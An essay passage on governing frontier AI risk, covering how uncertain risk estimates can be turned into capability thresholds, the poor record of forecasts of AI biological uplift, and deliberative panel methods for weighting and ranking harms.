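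This handles uncertainty better than multiplying worst cases. Suppose each of four factors could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If all four were at their worst, the estimate would be off by a factor of 81. But independent errors partly cancel, so a 90% range for the estimate extends only about ninefold in either direction.

The weakest step is predicting criminals' behavior from a benchmark score. A test can show whether a model finds a software flaw, but someone still has to guess how many more people will attempt an attack as a result. Simulated experts may also agree with one another because they were trained on the same text. Once models score 100%, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the benchmark can't measure any further increase in risk.

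### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues suggest a way to use such estimates without relying on them for every release. As in the earlier calculation for the invented weapon, analysts start from an acceptable level of risk and work back to a capability threshold that a company can test its models against. Ideally a regulator sets the level of risk, and the company sets it only if no regulator has.

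In the GovAI estimate, 10 percentage points of uplift among science graduates add 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. If that is right and risk rises in proportion to uplift, a regulator that allows AI to add at most 0.1 points to the yearly chance would set the capability threshold at about 1.2 points of uplift. Detecting an effect that small in a task that about 7% of people complete without AI would take a trial with roughly 7,000 people in each group, so a company would again have to test an easier task or require safeguards before it could measure the effect.

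Starting with risk also keeps companies from accidentally accepting far more risk from one capability than from another. Koessler and colleagues criticize companies for asking mainly whether a capability could cause a disaster, rather than how likely it is to cause one, which can make a threshold too strict.

The regulator has to define which harms the limit covers and over what period. US space regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast damage from a rocket launch. They replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same. If an AI regulator allowed a 0.1% risk for each category, a company could triple the biological risk it was allowed by splitting biology into viruses, bacteria and toxins. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on harm within 12 months would fit the business year but not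 cover a weapon that takes several years to develop.

The European code leaves room for this approach, because companies may build estimates of risk into their capability tiers.

### Are the numbers too uncertain to govern by?

Koessler and colleagues regard the unreliability of risk estimates as the main argument against risk thresholds. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

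The forecasters' record supports the objection. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in the large laboratory trial, but only 5% did. Specialists in biosecurity and virology were less accurate than superforecasters. Experts have also erred in the other direction. Most of those in the 2025 survey expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the institute published the results.

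A number can also do harm if people trust it more than they should. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to estimate the risk as just below the limit, and the uncertainty is so large that it can probably find a respectable argument for doing so. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outside assessors estimate separate steps, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it, so that nobody can easily adjust an answer to reach a desired total. Regulators could also make their own estimates.

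The main reply is that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the judgments. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk and some trade-off between harm and benefit, even if nobody writes them down. The unwritten guesses behind a threshold such as "meaningful help for novices" are just as uncertain as those in a calculation, and harder for an outsider to correct.

This reply is convincing about how to set thresholds, but less convincing about using a calculated risk to approve a release. Vague thresholds do hide the same uncertainty, but the calculation may still be too inaccurate to distinguish a 0.09% risk from a 0.11% one.

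Rough estimates can be good enough to rank risks. Suppose each of two estimates has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value, and their errors are independent. If one estimate is 1,000 times the other, the ranking has a more than 99.9% chance of being right. The chance falls to about 88% if the larger estimate is ten times the smaller, and to about 71% if it is three times the smaller. A company could therefore act on large gaps and treat small ones as ties.

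The Bureau of Reclamation has long worked with uncertain estimates, and two of its rules would suit AI. Its staff must justify action or inaction with a written argument that covers the dam's design, its condition and their confidence in the estimate, not merely which side of the guideline the dam falls on. They also may not use a low estimate to remove a standard safety feature just to save money. Under a similar rule, an AI company could use a high estimate as a reason to add safeguards but could not drop its existing filters because of a low estimate alone.

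### Setting the weights openly

Even with good estimates, someone has to choose how much a permanent loss should count compared with a temporary one, or a fast death compared with a slow one. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, developed a procedure for groups to make these choices. They were responding to earlier ranking exercises in which each risk was described differently, which made comparison difficult, and no one checked whether another group would produce the same ranking.

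In one method for ranking risks, participants receive a summary of each risk that covers the same features, such as expected deaths, injuries and how well scientists understand it. They rank the risks themselves and then discuss them as a group. They also state how much each feature matters to them, and the organizers use these weights to calculate a second ranking. If the two rankings disagree, participants can reconsider either one.

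*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the procedure with 218 risk managers, who ranked dangers to students at an imaginary middle school. Direct and calculated rankings were reasonably consistent, and groups tended to produce similar rankings even when they disagreed about the importance of particular features. A later study, *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations*, compared the method with a national survey about threats to the United States and found that deliberation produced better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias.

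For AI, a panel could compare events that differ in the units a company wants to combine. Suppose its members judge that a cyberattack that kills 100 people and permanently destroys a country's land records is as bad as one that kills 130 people and leaves the records intact, which values the records at 30 deaths. If they then say that losing the records of two such countries, with no deaths, is less bad than an accident that kills 40 people, the organizers can point out that their first answer implies the two losses are as bad as 60 deaths. The panel might change one of its answers or explain why the second loss matters less.

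A school bus crash is much more familiar than a loss of control over AI, so the good results from the middle school may not carry over. Panel members would judge events that nobody has experienced, using summaries written by someone else. If the company wrote the summaries, it could influence the ranking without changing the weights. A panel of its own employees might also weigh the benefits of a release differently from a panel of the people who would bear the risk.

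A ranking also leaves out how far apart the risks are. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security faced this problem when comparing threats as different as terrorism and the spread of invasive species. If a panel ranks a new pandemic first and attacks on hospitals second, the pandemic could be slightly worse or 1,000 times worse, and a company would divide its safety budget very differently in the two cases. Panels are therefore better suited to setting the weights in an estimate of harm than to replacing the estimate.
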